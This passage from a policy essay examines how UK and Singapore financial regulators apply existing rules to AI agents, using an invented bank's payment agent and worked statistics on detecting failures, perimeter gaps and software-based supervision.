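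The Consumer Duty covers harms that the law on automated decisions misses. If the payment agent keeps asking a customer for clearer payslips while her late fees build up, a court may struggle to find a decision that she can contest. The Duty doesn't require one. The bank has put an unreasonable barrier between the customer and the help she needs, and it could have foreseen the harm. Sending a letter about her arrears to her old address could also breach the Duty.

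But the Duty does not guarantee her a good outcome. The FCA judges a firm against the standard reasonably expected of a prudent firm selling the same product to the same kind of customer. She also cannot sue the bank for breaching the Duty itself, though she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

### What the Mills Review found

In late 2025 Sheldon Mills, one of the FCA's senior executives, began a review for its board of how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. He published a list of questions in January 2026 and received 140 written responses. In July the FCA published his conclusion that "the current regulatory framework does not need to be replaced". The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that the review recommends neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform.

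That conclusion was predictable. The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), which invited those responses, had already said that the task was "not to rewrite these frameworks" and that recommending major legal changes would be premature. Mills had also helped to build the Consumer Duty. He therefore had less reason to look for problems, which makes his account of where the rules come under strain more informative than his overall verdict.

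The review uses Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, which range from level 1, where a person operates the AI, to level 5, where a person only observes it. The payment agent is at level 4.

| Rules | Level at which they first become harder to apply | Difficulty at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers regime | 4 | Overseeing the system is more challenging, though it is still clear who is accountable. |
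| Consumer Duty | 4 | Firms find it harder to show that customers understood and consented. |
| Boundary between guidance and regulated advice | 3 | Continuous recommendations may resemble regulated advice. |
| Limits of the FCA's remit | 2 | Companies outside the remit may influence customers' decisions. |
| Operational resilience (keeping services running) | 1 | One supplier's failure may disrupt many firms at once. |

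These placements are judgments that the review does not test against cases, but they fit the invented bank fairly well. The bank is clearly responsible for the payment agent, but it may find it hard to prove that it has the agent under control.

### Whether anyone sees the outcome in time

A duty about outcomes protects people only if someone notices a bad outcome soon enough to act. The FCA's review warns that AI may make thousands of tiny decisions over time, and that customers may suffer harm before they know about it.

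Suppose 20% of the bank's repayment plans normally fail, and the bank counts a plan as failed if the customer misses two of the first three monthly payments. An update to the agent then makes a further 5% of plans unaffordable, spread evenly across customers, and all of those fail. Among the first month's 10,000 plans, failures rise from about 2,000 to 2,400, more than chance could explain. But the bank doesn't have the full figure until three months later, by which time the agent has put about 2,000 people on plans they cannot afford.

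A lender with 200 plans a month might not notice the increase, because its failures would rise from about 40 to 48, and chance alone often moves that number between 29 and 51. The lender owes its customers the same duty as the large bank but has much weaker evidence of whether it is meeting it.

A defender of the Duty can reply that the FCA does not have to wait for customers to miss payments. The bank must avoid foreseeable harm and knows that agents sometimes enter wrong figures, so it should check the figures they enter against customers' accounts from the first day. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument, because the Duty now protects the customer by requiring a sensible process. The bank then needs to know which processes the FCA considers sensible.

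### Whether a firm can tell that it complies

A bank can learn what prudent firms do with an established product by looking at its competitors, but with agents the competitors are still working that out too. Lawyers at two banks might read the same Duty differently without either being obviously wrong. One bank's lawyers might conclude that an employee must spend ten minutes on each of the 10,000 plans, which takes 1,667 hours a month, while the other's might accept a sample of 300, which takes 50 hours.

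In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to show that they have it under control. It also called for stress tests based on AI-related shocks.

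Firms had a similar complaint but drew a milder conclusion. According to the FCA, respondents to the Mills Review wanted to know how to interpret the system but did not want it changed. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a response on behalf of large banks, insurers and investment firms, identified a need for "targeted clarity" about existing frameworks. Even UK Finance, which warned against premature guidance, accepted that regulators might address "specific points of genuine uncertainty".

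In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow set out the trade-off between detailed rules and general standards. A detailed rule takes more work to write, because the regulator must work out the answer in advance. A general standard takes more work to apply, because everyone subject to it must work out the answer for themselves. A detailed rule is therefore worth writing when the same question comes up often. If 100 lenders each pay £50,000 for advice on how many of an agent's decisions to check, they spend £5 million on one question. The FCA could answer it once for much less, though a wrong answer would mislead all 100.

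The FCA has since provided some answers. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision of firms and from schemes in which firms test AI with its support. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

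Its November statement on agentic AI went further. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a firm should be able to show that it understands:

- how much autonomy its systems have
- what risks they create
- which controls it needs to manage those risks, both in real time and under stress

The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) likewise presents the statement as a reminder of firms' existing obligations.

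Under these expectations, the bank cannot blame its supplier or run the payment agent without knowing what the agent can do. But a bank could fully understand its agent's autonomy, risks and controls and still not know whether to check 300 cases a month or all 10,000. Published examples help most when a firm's agent resembles one they describe.

The statement also covers customers who use their own agents to deal with a firm. According to Albu, the firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities it would take on. This is useful preparation for cases like that of the customer whose agent paid the wrong plumber, but it does not determine whether she or her bank loses the £600.

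### Products outside the regulator's remit

A duty, however clear, protects people only if it applies to the company concerned. A British company needs the FCA's permission only if it carries on certain activities by way of business, such as arranging loans or giving investment advice. The Treasury and Parliament decide which activities count, and lawyers call this boundary the perimeter.

The boundary of regulation depends on the activity, so it is technology-neutral too. But a chatbot can gradually cross it as it takes on new tasks. Suppose a customer who is behind on her loan asks a general-purpose chatbot what "default interest" means. Explaining a term is not a regulated activity. A month later the same chatbot has her bank statements and tells her which debt to pay first, which looks much more like regulated debt advice. After another update it offers to find her a new loan and fill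 in the application, which may be credit broking. She has used the same product throughout and probably hasn't noticed any change in its legal status.

Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that technology companies may need to reassess their position as they add functions. The FCA warns them that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation, and that it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It also expects AI providers to publish clear disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models generate. The FCA can enforce its rules against the firms it authorises, but it has far less power over a company that stays just outside its regulatory perimeter.

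Many people already use such products. For the Mills Review, the polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 British bank customers online in April 2026. Among those managing debts, 17% said they used AI to help. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress if financial advice from a general-purpose AI service went wrong. The others thought they had protection or did not know.

People were more cautious about letting AI act. The survey found that 36% would use AI that only assists them, 30% would use AI that acts with their permission, and 20% would use AI that acts by itself within goals they had set. Respondents were answering about imagined products, and people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others. Programmers gave Claude Code more freedom as they got used to it, so the 20% could rise, but it could also fall after a few well-publicised losses.

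The FCA's review reports that regulated firms complain they cannot offer the personalised support that unregulated chatbots give freely. Consumer advisers and advocacy groups told the review that people were already making poor financial decisions because of inaccurate or incomplete AI output. The review recommended that the FCA examine, within three to six months, general-purpose language models outside its perimeter, and then either change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are. It also suggested that the FCA seek new powers in the longer term.

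Other regulators cover some of these issues. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the FCA and the British regulators for competition, data protection and communications. According to Financial Institutions News, all four agree that existing regimes cover AI agents. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes the forum's March 2026 paper as showing how agents trigger several sets of rules at once and expose gaps between them. Existing regimes can apply to agents and still leave such gaps. For example, if a chatbot uses a customer's health data to steer her towards an expensive loan from a company that pays for referrals, several regulators each have an interest in part of what happened, but perhaps none is responsible for the loan she ended up with.

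### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore has published more advice specifically about agents. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a voluntary framework for organisations in any industry. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the digital ministry, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users use agents responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added case studies and advice on systems with several agents, agents from other companies, and automation bias.

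The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has worked with the industry on more technical advice. In March, MAS and 24 firms completed a toolkit that covers agentic AI as well as older kinds, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). In July, a white paper proposed checkpoints that verify and record each action before an agent takes it. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) says firms have tested the idea in areas including payments, wealth management and compliance reviews.

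At the invented bank, such a checkpoint would stop the £800 only if it compared the figure with the customer's accounts.

On 7 October 2026, MAS also issued guidelines on AI risk, but these are less specific to agents than the rest. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and that firms may adapt them to their own risks. As in Britain, a firm remains accountable for AI that another company supplies, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, though it can affect how MAS rates a firm. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would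 be useful.

The two countries therefore differ less than they first appear to. Both rely mainly on general expectations and non-binding advice. A Singaporean bank has more of that advice to use when it designs an agent, while a British bank owes its customers a stronger general duty.

Both must also deal with customers' own agents. Chia, the head of MAS, spoke in November about enabling safe AI agents (*Advancing the Future of Finance*, 2026). He has warned consumers not to give agents their login details (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol so that banks can check an agent's identity and authority. The Mills Review recommended something similar for Britain, preferably as part of the FCA's existing work on sharing financial data, but acknowledged that this work may develop more slowly than the agents.

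### How fast detailed rules go out of date

Singapore's experience gives some support to the claim that detail ages quickly. The authority updated its framework for agents after only four months. The MAS guidelines, proposed in November 2025, have taken longer. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* reports that the proposal already included detecting drift, deactivating systems and validating them again after significant changes. But the final requirements on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect only in October 2028, nearly three years after the proposal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models while working on his review.

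Rules about what a system may do seem to last longer than rules about how it is built. If a regulator had required banks in 2024 to set a language model's temperature to zero so that its decisions were repeatable, a bank using Claude Opus 5 could not comply, because the model does not accept that setting. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading date from 2017 and are also very detailed, but they still work for orders that start with generative AI because they limit the size, price and number of orders, regardless of how the software works.

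Regulators have an alternative to a general duty or a rule about AI, because a rule can be specific without mentioning technology. British lenders must already show forbearance to customers in arrears, for example by considering whether to suspend charges. The FCA could add that a lender must check a customer's surplus against her accounts before setting up a plan, whoever or whatever entered the figure. That rule would have caught the £800. The check would be less reliable when the accounts are out of date, so the lender would need a way to record a better figure.

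Guidance is easier to revise than law, which also weakens the argument that rules about a specific technology soon go out of date. The FCA revised its examples of good practice six weeks after publishing them, and it plans to update its page on agents regularly. Its proposed Agentic Policy Sprint, which will bring together firms, technology companies and policymakers, could supply new material. But a small lender may struggle to keep up with a page that changes every few weeks.

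### Supervision by software

The FCA might also see outcomes sooner if it watched firms continuously. Its review recommends an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI tools monitor complaints, prices and customer outcomes across firms in near real time. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the regulator has since said it plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes faster.

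The main advantage is that a regulator can combine evidence from many firms. Suppose 20 banks use the same language model, and an update raises the share of faulty cases at each from 7.7% to 10%. Each bank checks 300 cases a month. At the old rate, it would expect about 23 faults, and the count would usually fall between 14 and 32 by chance, so a month with 30 looks normal. Together, the banks check 6,000 cases. At the old rate, they would expect about 460 faults, give or take 40, but they find 600. The FCA could see the problem in the first month if all 20 banks count faults in the same way.

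A 2019 academic proposal by Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, would remove the need for firms to report data at all. His "embedded supervision" is designed for markets that record assets on a shared digital ledger. Supervisors' software would read the ledger directly and check automatically whether firms were complying. Auer recognised that this works only if nobody can profit from rewriting the ledger afterwards.

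A shared ledger suits some duties better than others. It could show at any moment whether a bank holds enough assets to meet its obligations. For repayment plans, it would show that a customer had paid her £120 on time, but not that she had turned off her heating to afford it. The bank's notes and letters contain better evidence of such hardship, but another language model would probably have to read them, and it might misread them in the same way as the first.

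Continuous monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose the FCA's software checks 1,000 lenders a month, of which ten are harming customers. If it flags nine of those ten and 5% of the others, supervisors get about 59 alerts, and about 50 of them concern lenders that are not harming customers. A less sensitive setting would reduce the false alarms but miss more harm. The review warns that heavier monitoring could discourage firms from taking reasonable risks, and says the FCA should think carefully about its thresholds.

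Once firms know which figures the software monitors, they may also adjust their conduct to improve them. If the FCA tracked the share of plans that fail within three months, a bank could instruct its agent to set very low payments for that period and higher ones later. Fewer plans would fail within three months, but some customers would end up worse off.

Under the review's proposal, the regulator's own AI would prepare information requests and findings, and people would approve them. The FCA would depend on its supervisors to notice the software's mistakes, as the bank depends on its employees. It would also need timely, structured data from every firm it monitors. Large banks could probably supply this first, while smaller firms would need simpler systems or more time. For some years, the FCA might therefore have the least data on the small lenders that are least able to spot a failing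 agent themselves.
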